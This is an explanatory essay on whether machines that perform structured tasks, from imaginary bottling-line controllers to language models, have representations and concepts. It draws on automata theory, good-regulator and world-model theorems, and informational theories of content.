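# When a Machine That Performs a Structured Task Has Concepts and Representations

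## What does it mean to say that a machine has a concept or a representation?

On a bottling line, a conveyor belt carries bottles through stations that fill, cap, inspect, label and pack them, while an electronic controller times the stations' movements. The controller's task has many steps that depend on one another, and people who work beside it readily say that it "knows" a bottle has arrived or "thinks" the cap is on. Whether those words describe anything in the controller is a question for the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, which study what thoughts are and how physical things can have them. The same question arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can write sensible instructions for running a bottling line although they learned mostly from text.

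Three claims about the controller are easily confused. The weakest is that an engineer needs the concept of an assembly line to explain why the capper comes down when it does. This is a claim about the engineer. Astronomers likewise need the concept of an orbit to describe a planet, but nobody infers that the planet has that concept. A stronger claim is that something inside the controller stands for a part of the line, as a pin on a map stands for a town. The strongest is that the controller itself has the concept of a bottle, a process or an assembly line.

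One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a chess computer. It may make perfect sense to say that the computer thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. A system can also have an inner stand-in for something without having a concept of it. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds of "r" and "l", so something in them sorts the sounds into categories. But Shea (2024) points out in *Concepts* that listeners need not have any representation of the "r" sound that they can use in deliberate thinking.

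### Four machines

Four imaginary controllers help to keep the claims separate. All of them are inventions, much simpler than anything in a modern factory.

The timed machine lowers a capper every two seconds, whether or not a bottle is there. If the belt delivers a bottle every two seconds, the machine caps them all. If the belt runs empty, the machine keeps pressing down caps with no bottles beneath them.

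The sensor machine shines a light beam across the belt and lowers the capper when something breaks the beam. The capper stays up during gaps, but it will also come down on a worker's glove.

The tracking machine works further down the line, where a camera inspects each bottle three belt steps before an ejector, an arm that knocks bad bottles off the belt. By the time a bad bottle reaches the arm, the camera is facing a different one, so the machine needs a memory. It stores each result as a bit (0 for a pass, 1 for a fail) in a row of three cells, and with every step of the belt each bit shifts one place. The bit that drops out at the end works the ejector. Here is the passage of one bad bottle, with good ones before and behind it:

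| Belt step | Camera result | Three cells after the step | Ejector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | 1 0 0 | still |
| 2 | pass | 0 1 0 | still |
| 3 | pass | 0 0 1 | still |
| 4 | pass | 0 0 0 | fires |

The planning machine has symbols for stations (FILLER, CAPPER, LABELLER), parts (BOTTLE, CAP, LABEL) and steps (FILL, CLOSE, MOVE), and rules for combining them into sequences of work. If a customer wants the bottles labelled before they are filled, the machine can combine the same symbols into a sequence it has never run.

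Machines similar to the tracking machine are used in industry. On a forum for control engineers, Dean1278, in *siemens s7 300 shift register*, asked how to build one for an eye-drop line with three bottles between the camera and the reject station. Rockwell Automation's *BSL (bit shift left)*, a manual page for the company's controllers, describes an instruction that shifts a row of bits, and suggests using it on a bottling line "where each bit represents a bottle". This wording does little to settle whether the bits are representations, because engineers will say "represents" of any bit that they have assigned to a bottle. Machine-learning practitioners are no stricter. They often use "representation" for any pattern of activity in a network that correlates with a feature of the input, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Philosophers usually reserve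 the word for an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it.

### States, vehicles and contents

Computer science has a standard way to describe such machines without any talk of representation. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input. In 1959 Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, defined it as a system of four things: a finite set S of states, a table M that gives a next state for every pair of a state and an input symbol, a starting state s₀, and a set F of final states that count as the answer "yes". A controller has to move things instead of answering yes or no, so its designer attaches outputs to the states or to the moves between them. In the tracking machine S has eight members, from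 000 to 111. If the present state is (a, b, c) and the camera delivers the result r, then

M((a, b, c), r) = (r, a, b),

and the bit c goes to the ejector.

Rabin and Scott extend the table from single inputs to whole sequences by the rule M(s, wσ) = M(M(s, w), σ). The machine runs through the sequence w first, then looks up one more move for the last symbol σ. The state is therefore all that the machine retains of its past. After ten thousand bottles, the tracking machine's state depends only on the last three results, so two histories that end in the same three results have the same effect on what it does next.

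The definition is deliberately independent of how the machine is built. The machine can be made of wires, tubes or relays, as long as the table is the same. Nothing in the table is specific to bottles either, so the same eight states and the same rule could be used to throw misprinted letters out of a mail sorter. The planning machine is also a finite automaton, because its memory is finite, and Rabin and Scott allow for machines with billions of states. Calling something an automaton therefore leaves open whether its states are about anything, so calling it "just an automaton" is no argument against its having concepts.

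Calling a state a representation adds the claim that it is related in some way to the world. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. In the tracking machine, it is the electrical charge in a memory cell. The content is what the vehicle is about, and it determines when the vehicle is correct. If the bit in the middle cell represents anything, its content is something like "the bottle one step past the camera is bad". An engineer could replace the memory cells with pins on a rotating drum without changing the content. Moving the same circuit to the mail sorter would change the content, because its bits would then be about letters.

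Suppose a worker now replaces the bad bottle on the belt with a good one. The 1 moves along as before, and the arm knocks the good bottle into the bin. Every part worked as its designer intended, but the machine acted on an internal state with false content, which is misrepresentation. If the arm instead jams and lets a bad bottle through, that is only a breakdown, because the bit was right. For Millière and Buckner, the capacity for error separates a representation from a reflex or a mere causal effect. When the timed machine presses a cap onto an empty belt, the task has gone wrong, but none of the machine's states varied with the presence of bottles, so it is hard to find one that was mistaken. The sensor machine is a less clear case. If a glove blocks the beam, perhaps one of the machine's states wrongly indicates a bottle, or perhaps it rightly indicates an interrupted beam. The answer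 depends on what information the state carries, how the machine uses it and what job the state has.

### Concepts and conceptions

A concept is a component of thought that a thinker can reuse and combine with others. The thoughts "the bottle is full" and "the bottle is cracked" share the concept of a bottle. The tracking machine's bit marks a bottle at a certain place as bad, but no part of the bit stands for bottles in general and could be reused in the thought that a bottle is full. The planning machine does reuse its BOTTLE symbol in one order of work after another. Theorists dispute whether this is enough for the machine to have a concept, and many require that concepts recombine freely, as in the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint.

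Shea calls concepts recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. Taken strictly, this description would probably exclude all four machines, whatever went on inside them. But he also allows that concepts could turn out to occur in non-conscious processing, so it is still worth asking whether a controller has them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three main views of what a concept is. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, which are particular items inside the thinker. Others take them to be abilities: to have the concept of a cat might be to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. A third group takes them to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express and that thinkers grasp, though critics object that "grasping" is an unexplained metaphor. Behaviour is direct evidence of a concept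 if concepts are abilities, but only indirect evidence if they are inner representations. On the ability view, the sensor machine has at best a crude ability to tell bottles from other things, and no ability to draw inferences about them.

A conception, by contrast, is the body of information that a thinker connects with a concept. An operator and a glassmaker both have the concept of a bottle, but their conceptions differ because the operator knows which shapes tip over at the capper and the glassmaker knows how fast the glass may cool. Shea uses the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a person who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles. The belief is false, since arthritis is inflammation of the joints, but the person's concept still refers to the same disease as the doctor's. Otherwise the doctor could not correct the mistake. Similarly, a machine with odd or missing information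 about bottles may still have the concept of a bottle. Storing many facts under the heading "bottle" does not by itself prove that it has the concept.

### Language models

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program made up of layers of simple units, with numerical weights that set how strongly one unit affects another. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence, it computes a probability for each possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", "be" should get a high probability. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares these predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, often over trillions of words. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list with information from other tokens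 according to their relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". Researchers who look for representations inside a language model mainly study these lists of numbers, called its activations.

This first stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample prompts with suitable responses and on human rankings of its answers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also undergo reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers in fields like mathematics, where answers can be checked. "It only predicts the next word" is thus a poor description of a finished chatbot. Millière and Buckner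 call the inference behind it the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Exposing the fallacy does not by itself show that a model has concepts, since its successes could still come from memory and shallow patterns.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the study of language, and Firestone (2020) argues for applying it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed" or lose their way in sentences with several nested clauses because of limits on memory and attention, even though they know the grammar. A system can also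 perform well without the competence a task is meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of nerves.

Psychologists who showed babies puppet shows found that they stared longer at objects that floated without support. Firestone concludes that babies who drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity have the knowledge but lack the motor control to display it. Language models offer similar cases. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested models' grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better English and by comparing the probabilities they gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The models often did better when their probabilities were compared, so the explicit question itself caused part of their failure on it. *Agentic Large Language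 Models*, a 2026 survey, makes the general point that passing or failing one test does not settle whether a system has a capacity.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model that can't use the required format to answer a question about another person's false belief may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible endings.

A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason, which is the more familiar problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how BERT, an earlier language model, handled a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that BERT relied on the rule of thumb that the second sentence follows if all its words occur in the first. The rule wrongly implies that "the filler stopped the capper" follows from "the capper stopped the filler". A test will not reveal this flaw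 if word overlap and real implication mostly coincide in its examples. A giant table of memorised sums would likewise pass an arithmetic test made up of those sums. Millière and Rathkopf deny that such a table is competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases, but they would credit a network with competence if it had learned a general method, however unlike the human one.

For these reasons Millière and Buckner hold that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further findings can overturn it. When a belt delivers a bottle every two seconds, the timed machine and the sensor machine produce identical rows of capped bottles. Each row gives some reason to think that the machine responds to bottles, but a single gap in the supply removes that reason for the timed machine and strengthens it for the sensor machine. A success is stronger evidence when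 the test excludes more rival explanations, so Millière and Buckner recommend unfamiliar test items, careful controls and a study of the mechanisms inside the model.

Competence has more than one definition, and the choice affects whether competence implies representation. Firestone equates competence with a system's underlying knowledge, its internal rules and states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes it, with some simplification, as the internal capabilities for representation and inference that go with a task. On that definition, inferring competence from success also means inferring representations. Millière and Rathkopf want to avoid assuming human-like knowledge, so they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A machine might have that capacity without representing anything. The timed machine never misses a bottle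 when the belt is perfectly regular. Whether it is then competent at capping depends on whether a perfectly regular belt is a fair ideal condition or does part of the task for the machine.

Three questions remain once the terms are defined. What does a machine's success at a structured task imply about its internal workings? What makes an internal state count as a representation, and what more does a concept require? And when we say that a machine has a concept, are we stating a fact about it or only choosing a convenient way to predict and explain what it does?

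## Does performing a structured task show that the machine represents it?

Some facts about the inside of a machine follow from its behaviour alone. If a machine has to act differently later because of what happened earlier, something in it must differ in the meantime. John Myhill and Anil Nerode made this precise for finite automata in 1957. Their theorem gives the smallest number of internal states an automaton needs to perform a given task, so we can infer from successful performance that the automaton has at least that many states, without assuming anything about representation.

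### The states a task requires

The theorem concerns automata that read a string of symbols and answer yes or no. Two strings, x and y, belong to the same class if xz and yz should get the same answer for every continuation z. If x and y belong to different classes, the automaton must be in different states after reading them, because the same continuation from the same state always leads to the same answer. Strings in the same class can share a state, so the smallest automaton for the task has exactly one state for each class. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite automaton can perform the task.

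An automaton that reads a binary number from left to right and tests whether it is divisible by three needs three states, one for each possible remainder. The strings 1 and 100 (one and four) both leave a remainder of 1. If the same digits follow both strings, either both or neither of the resulting numbers will be divisible by three, so the automaton can treat the two strings alike.

A controller produces movements instead of answers, so two histories require different states if some continuation calls for different movements after one than after the other. If two histories of the tracking machine differ anywhere in their last three results, at some point in the next three steps the ejector should fire after one and stay still after the other. Three results with two possible values each give 2³ = 8 sequences, so the machine needs at least eight states, which is exactly how many its row of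 three cells has. If the ejector stood ten steps from the camera, the machine would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

This count depends on which sequences of bottles can occur on the line. If no three bottles in a row ever included two bad ones, four states would be enough: one for when no bad bottle is on its way to the ejector, and one for each of the three places a bad bottle could be. To perform the task, a machine needs to keep only the distinctions that could matter later, given the inputs that can occur.

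Much orderly behaviour requires even less. The sensor machine needs no memory of past bottles, and the timed machine needs no state that depends on bottles at all. On a line of twenty stations that each act when a bottle arrives, the bottles go through filling, capping and labelling in the right order. No station needs to store anything about that order, because the layout of the belt enforces it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without internal representations of the world.

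### One performance, many mechanisms

Where a task does require internal states, the theorem fixes their minimum number but does not determine how the machine encodes them. An engineer could build the tracking machine without shifting any bits. Each result would stay in its cell, and a pointer would move round the three cells, marking the oldest result. The machine would send that result to the ejector and store the newest in its place. With three pointer positions and eight patterns of bits, this machine has 24 states, and its ejector moves exactly as it does in the machine that shifts bits.

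A stranger design would keep eight states, assign the eight three-bit patterns to them at random, and look up each next pattern in a table. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to make the assignment. Only 48 of them give each bottle its own cell (six ways to order the cells, times eight ways to choose whether 1 or 0 means "bad" in each). In most of the others, an engineer who opened the machine would find the eight states it needs, but no single cell that records the result for any one bottle.

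The theorem also doesn't determine what the states are about. One reason is that the same circuit could sort letters. Another is that the theorem groups histories by what the machine has to do next, so the pattern 0 1 0 could be a record that the middle bottle is bad or an instruction to fire on the second step from now. Both descriptions are consistent with every movement the machine makes.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of the gap between behaviour and mechanism, a machine that holds conversations using a database of all possible sensible exchanges. At each turn it searches for an entry that begins with the conversation so far and types out the next line. Millière and Buckner explain that Block meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which takes the ability to pass for a human in typed conversation as a sign of intelligence. His machine would pass,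 but the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who compiled the database.

A similar table could run the ejector. For a batch of twenty bottles it would have 2²⁰ rows, a little over a million, each listing one possible sequence of camera results and the movements that go with it. It would behave like the row of three bits throughout the batch. It would make all the distinctions the task requires and many that it does not, since most of the rows differ only in results that no longer matter. The table has no entry for a twenty-first bottle, but the three bits would keep working. A test with longer batches would therefore distinguish the two, although someone could have prepared a table large enough for any given test.

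Practical limits make such lookup tables a poor explanation of real systems. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are machines of Block's kind. The models memorise some of their training text verbatim, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Block's example still shows that we cannot deduce a machine's internal organisation from its behaviour over a limited range, because a mechanism with none of the organisation an observer would naturally suppose could produce the same behaviour.

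Networks that people have built can also produce the same output while differing internally, though the differences are less extreme. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each generate a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. Others learned to produce the same pictures by the usual method of training, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. Each unit in such a network computes a value for every point of the picture, so the researchers could display each unit's contribution as an image and see that the two kinds of network differed internally. Changing one weight in the bred skull network could produce an orderly result, such as an opening mouth, while similar changes in the trained network tended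 to distort the picture haphazardly.

Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesize that large models share this pattern, but pictures from tiny networks are weak evidence for that. The comparison does show that a network can produce a correct output without an orderly internal representation of what it produces. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the point more generally by distinguishing two kinds of equivalence. Two networks can match in all their observed behavior yet respond differently when someone intervenes on them.

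### The governor and the angle of its arms

Lookup tables and scrambled codes store information in a recognisable way, but James Watt's governor, a much older machine, raises the question of whether successful control needs stored symbols at all. The governor keeps a steam engine at a nearly constant speed while its load and steam pressure vary. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

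In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to challenge the assumption that intelligent behaviour must come from computation. He suggested that an engineer thinking in computational terms would divide the task into steps: measure the speed, compare it with the target, measure the steam pressure, calculate a new valve setting, and apply it. Such a device would need internal symbols for speed and pressure. Watt's governor has no such separate steps or symbols. Its arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and van Gelder thought that equations for how they change together explain the governor better than representations do.

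Van Gelder considered the natural objection that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. He replied that a correlation between the two is not enough for representation, and that even the correlation is simple only while the engine runs steadily. If the spindle turns at a constant rate Ω and the arms have length l, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by cos θ = g/(lΩ²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Each constant speed above a minimum therefore has its own angle. But while the speed is changing, the heavy balls lag behind, and the same angle can occur at different speeds.

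In a 1998 reply, William Bechtel defended the natural view, arguing that the angle stands in for the speed because of how the governor uses it. The linkage sets the valve according to the angle, and this steadies the engine only because the angle varies with the speed. Without that fact, we could not explain why the device works.

Van Gelder seems right that the governor does not calculate. But a state can stand for something without being used in a calculation, and the tracking machine's bits, which only move along a row, may be an example. The lag is not a strong objection to Bechtel either, because a slow thermometer still indicates the temperature, even if it is sometimes wrong. A difficulty for his view is that if the angle is a representation just because it is a regular effect of the speed and causes the valve to move, then the current in the sensor machine's light detector is one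 too, and so might be many ordinary links in a causal chain. Van Gelder and Bechtel agree that the governor works and on how it works, so its success is not evidence for one view over the other.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

Some cyberneticists, who study control in machines and animals, thought that successful performance could show that a system represents its task. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that regulation requires modelling. From this, they concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

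In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the system is in some condition s, the regulator makes a response r, and the two together produce an outcome z = ψ(r, s). Regulation is successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

Suppose small and large bottles arrive at a filler, which can pour a small or a large measure. If the filler chooses at random for each small bottle, it fills some properly and floods others. Always making the same choice would reduce the variation. Conant and Ashby prove this in general by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes made two responses to the same condition that led to different outcomes, then shifting probability from one response to the other would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator would not have been optimal. All its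 responses to a given condition must therefore lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them does not change the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator thus has exactly one response for each condition, which means there is a mapping h from conditions to responses such that r = h(s).

In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping. The filler's mapping has two entries, a small measure for a small bottle and a large measure for a large one. Richens and colleagues object that the mapping may be constant, with the same response to every condition. The timed machine would then count as a model of a perfectly regular belt. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they regard these as unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism of the theorem's definitions of goodness and of a model. Under its definition of goodness,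 even a filler that flooded every bottle would count as good, because its outcomes would have zero entropy.

John Wentworth offers a more constructive criticism in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 blog post. He points out that the original proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's true condition, so it has nothing to reconstruct. His version gives the regulator only indirect data, and shows that every simplest optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first estimates the system's condition and then acts on the estimate. But the two are equivalent only in what they do, so the first might contain no estimate.

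Wentworth then describes conditions under which a regulator would have to store one. The regulator receives information in two rounds and must keep something from the first round until it acts. It must act optimally while storing as little as possible. The second round determines which of many tasks it faces, and the tasks are varied enough that any difference in what the first round revealed about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. The stored information must then correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first round of data.

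The tracking machine partly fits this description because it has to store each bottle's inspection result until the ejector acts. But it has only one decision to make about each bottle, so one bit per bottle is enough. If an operator could choose at the last moment whether to eject the cracked bottles, the underfilled ones or those with crooked labels, the machine would have to store more information about each bottle. The range of things a machine may have to do later is therefore better evidence of stored information than the length or neatness of a single routine. Even so, the result determines which information the machine stores but not how the machine encodes it.

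In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that the model be a property of the machine alone. They treat the machine and its surroundings as a pair of coupled systems, and an observer specifies which joint states count as good. The machine is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can then consistently interpret the machine's states as beliefs about its surroundings, and these beliefs change with each new input.

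The tracking machine's patterns are easy to interpret as beliefs, because each pattern fits some arrangements of good and bad bottles and excludes others, and the next camera result updates it in a sensible way. But the same theorem covers a machine with a single unchanging state, to which an observer can assign a "belief" that excludes nothing of interest. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and use it to explain why many artificial creatures can perform tasks with no apparent model. Another observer, with a different idea of what the machine is for, might assign it different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, even though the interpretation comes from outside. Their theorem thus supports a claim about how an observer can describe any successful regulator, but not the claim that every successful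 regulator contains a representation.

### Agents that cope with many changes and many goals

Two more recent results avoid the objection that the model may be trivial, because they apply only to machines that do much more than succeed at one task. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider machines that keep making good decisions after their environment changes. Suppose an inspection machine has to reject leaking bottles, but its camera sees only whether the label is damp. A leak makes the label damp, and so does a washer further up the line. While the washer is running, a damp label is weak evidence of a leak. If the operators switch the washer off and signal the change to the machine, a damp label becomes good evidence. If a machine decides well after every change of this kind, its decisions must reflect what causes what.

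Richens and Everitt prove this for almost all tasks within their assumptions. An observer who knows the machine's best decision after every such change, including random mixtures of changes, can reconstruct the network of causes behind the outcomes that matter, together with the probabilities. The observer does this by gradually varying a mixture and noting where the best decision switches from one option to another. If the machine is not quite optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to the machine's regret (the shortfall of its expected score from the best possible one) when the regret is small. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

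The proof makes two demanding assumptions. The machine must cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment, and its decision must not alter the conditions on which success depends. The inspection machine meets the second requirement because its verdict does not make a bottle leak, but a capping machine does not, because pressing down a cap changes the bottle. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such cases.

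Richens and colleagues study agents whose actions do change the environment and who face new goals instead of new surroundings. The environment has a finite number of conditions, which the agent can observe completely. The agent has at least two actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any condition to any other. Action a, taken in condition s, leads to condition s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent receives a goal and chooses actions according to a fixed rule, its policy. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one condition and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. An agent is competent to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its probability of success on every goal up to that depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability.

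From the policy of any such agent, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose that an attempt to seat a cap succeeds with probability 0.8, and that the agent has a failure rate of 0.1. If the agent is competent only to depth 2, the bound on the error is about 0.60, which is almost useless. At depth 101 it is about 0.06. Better performance and longer goals both require the policy to carry more accurate information. Even an agent with a high failure rate must carry accurate information if that rate holds for sufficiently long goals. Rare transitions are an exception, since the error can be large compared with their very small probabilities.

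In the proof, the observer in effect asks the agent to attempt the cap ten times and, for each value of r, to choose between aiming for at most r successes and aiming for more than r. An optimal agent aims for more than r when r is small and switches to at most r once r is large enough. If the true probability is 0.8, it switches at r = 8, so the observer can infer from its choices that the probability lies between about 0.74 and 0.84, without the agent having to report it. With a hundred attempts, the range narrows to a width of roughly 0.01.

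At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other method could give one. If an agent pursues only goals that its next action must achieve, even optimal performance reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability, because the agent needs only to choose the action most likely to work. A capper that always presses when a bottle is present behaves the same way whether pressing succeeds 60 or 99 per cent of the time.

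Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They generated random environments with 20 conditions and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for practical use, though these environments are far simpler than a factory floor. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything. It also requires less generality, so goals composed of only two different sub-goals are enough.

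These theorems show little about the four bottling machines. The timed machine, the sensor machine and the tracking machine each perform one fixed task and take no goals as input. The planning machine accepts different orders, but the theorem would apply to it only if it could fulfil nearly every possible order, including long ones. A machine can run an assembly line faultlessly for years without being nearly that general.

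### An extracted model and a model in use

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. In this sense, a sufficiently general agent must have learned one. Others use the term for something stronger, an internal structure that mirrors the system's surroundings and that the system needs in order to succeed. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem establishes a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

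Their result still does more than allow an observer to interpret the agent as having a model. With enough freedom, an observer can attribute some set of beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random. The model extracted from a general agent, by contrast, has to match the actual environment to within the stated error. A policy could not yield such a model by luck across so many goals, so the information must have reached the agent through learning or its design.

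A policy can contain information about the environment that the machine doesn't use as a model. An adaptation of Block's idea shows this. Suppose someone solves every goal up to depth 100 in a small environment and writes the best actions into a table, indexed by the goal, the progress made so far and the present condition. A machine that follows the table fully satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and an observer can extract accurate transition probabilities from its choices. But at each step the machine only reads a single entry. It doesn't store the probability that a cap will seat or compare the likely results of different actions. Only the person who made the table and the observer work with the probabilities.

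A defender of the inference can reply that such a table would be far too large to build for a realistic environment. A machine of reasonable size must exploit regularities that many goals share, and the transition probabilities are the obvious choice. This is a good reason to expect that capable systems often contain usable models, but it depends on limits on size and on how the system came about, and neither is part of the theorem. The trained networks in Kumar and colleagues' study were also compact, yet their internal structure was disorderly.

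Direct evidence of use has to come from inside the machine. If an engineer changes the tracking machine's middle bit from 0 to 1, the ejector fires on the second step afterwards, just as it would if a bad bottle had been in that position. The bit therefore helps guide the ejector. Millière and Buckner describe the same kind of evidence in language models. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Reading that information off the activations would not have shown that the model relied on it, only that it was present.

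Richens and colleagues argue that it is circular to expect a machine to behave sensibly after someone has altered its internal model, because this already assumes that the machine has a causal model. This is a problem for anyone who takes the sensible response for granted. It is less of a problem when an experimenter makes the change and observes what follows, as with the ejector, where the arm might have stayed still.

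The timed machine shows that interventions have a weakness too. An observer can work out the normal spacing of bottles from its two-second interval, and if an engineer lengthens the interval to three seconds, the machine behaves as it should for a slower belt. But if the belt slows down, the interval stays at two seconds and the capper comes down when no bottle is there.

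## What makes an internal state a representation?

Many states guide a machine's behaviour without representing anything. When a driver presses a brake pedal, pressure in a pipe passes the force on to the wheels. A mechanic can explain this without saying that the pressure stands for the driver's foot. Philosophers have tried to say what else a state needs to count as a representation, without assuming meaning or understanding, since a theory of representation should explain those. They started with the idea that a representation carries information about what it represents, then added conditions in response to counterexamples.

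### Carrying information

Smoke carries information about fire, and the rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of representation on this relation. On his strict definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so, given the state, is 1 under suitable background conditions. A looser definition, which Shea (2018) gives in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks only that the state make a difference to the probability. If F is a state of the machine and G a state of the world, F carries information about G when

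P(G | F) ≠ P(G).

Shea adds that a system can rely on a correlation only if the correlation holds for the same underlying reason in every case where the system relies on it. Suppose that someone falls ill after eating meat with a green tint and then avoids leaves of the same tint. If a bacterium causes the tint in the meat but an unrelated toxin causes it in the leaves, the new habit works only by luck.

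The tracking machine easily meets the looser definition, since a 1 in its middle cell makes it much more likely that the bottle one step past the camera is bad. On a regular belt, even the timed machine meets it. When its timer runs out, a bottle is probably under the capper, just as a station clock showing 9:15 makes it likely that the 9:15 train is leaving. The definition is also too weak to give a state one definite content. The bit in the middle cell correlates with the condition of a bottle, but more strongly with the camera's earlier output, and more strongly still with the bit that was in the first cell one step ago. Shea observes that in brains, too, the strongest correlates of a pattern of activity are usually other patterns of activity.

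The best-known difficulty is explaining how a representation can be wrong. A frog has visual cells that fire when a small dark object moves across its view, and the frog then flicks out its tongue. The object is usually a fly, but it may be a bee or a lead pellet tossed by an experimenter. It seems natural to say that the frog sometimes mistakes a bee for a fly. But if the cells sometimes fire at bees, the probability of a fly given the firing is below 1, so on Dretske's strict definition the firing never carries the information that a fly is there. It carries only the information that a fly, a bee or a pellet is there, which is true every time the cells fire. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because logicians call "or" statements disjunctions.

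Loosening the definition so that a state represents whatever it indicates most reliably does not help. Suppose that 90 per cent of the firings are at flies, 8 per cent at bees and 2 per cent at pellets (the figures are invented). The probability that a firing is at a fly is 0.90, at a fly or a bee 0.98, and at any of the three 1. The full list of triggers is always the most reliable match, so the state would represent the whole list and could never be wrong. Reliability is also a poor guide to content because an animal may do well to flee at a sign that only slightly raises the chance of a predator, since being eaten is much worse than running away for nothing.

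Dretske's first solution was to separate learning from later use. A state's content was the information it carried by the end of the learning period, and after that the state could occur without the thing it represented. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what marks the end of that period, since learning has no clear end. The solution also gives no content to innate states, which may include the frog's. Dretske accepted this and concluded that there were no innate beliefs or concepts.

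### Using the information

The use condition offers a different repair. It requires that the system's later processing depend on the information a state carries. This excludes tree rings, which carry information about age that nothing in the tree responds to, so they represent the tree's age only to people who count them. It also excludes wear on the ejector's hinge in the tracking machine, which correlates with the number of bad bottles so far, because no part of the controller responds to it. Neuroscientists apply a similar rule in practice. According to Shea, they are not interested in information carried by small differences in the timing of nerve signals unless other neurons can detect those differences.

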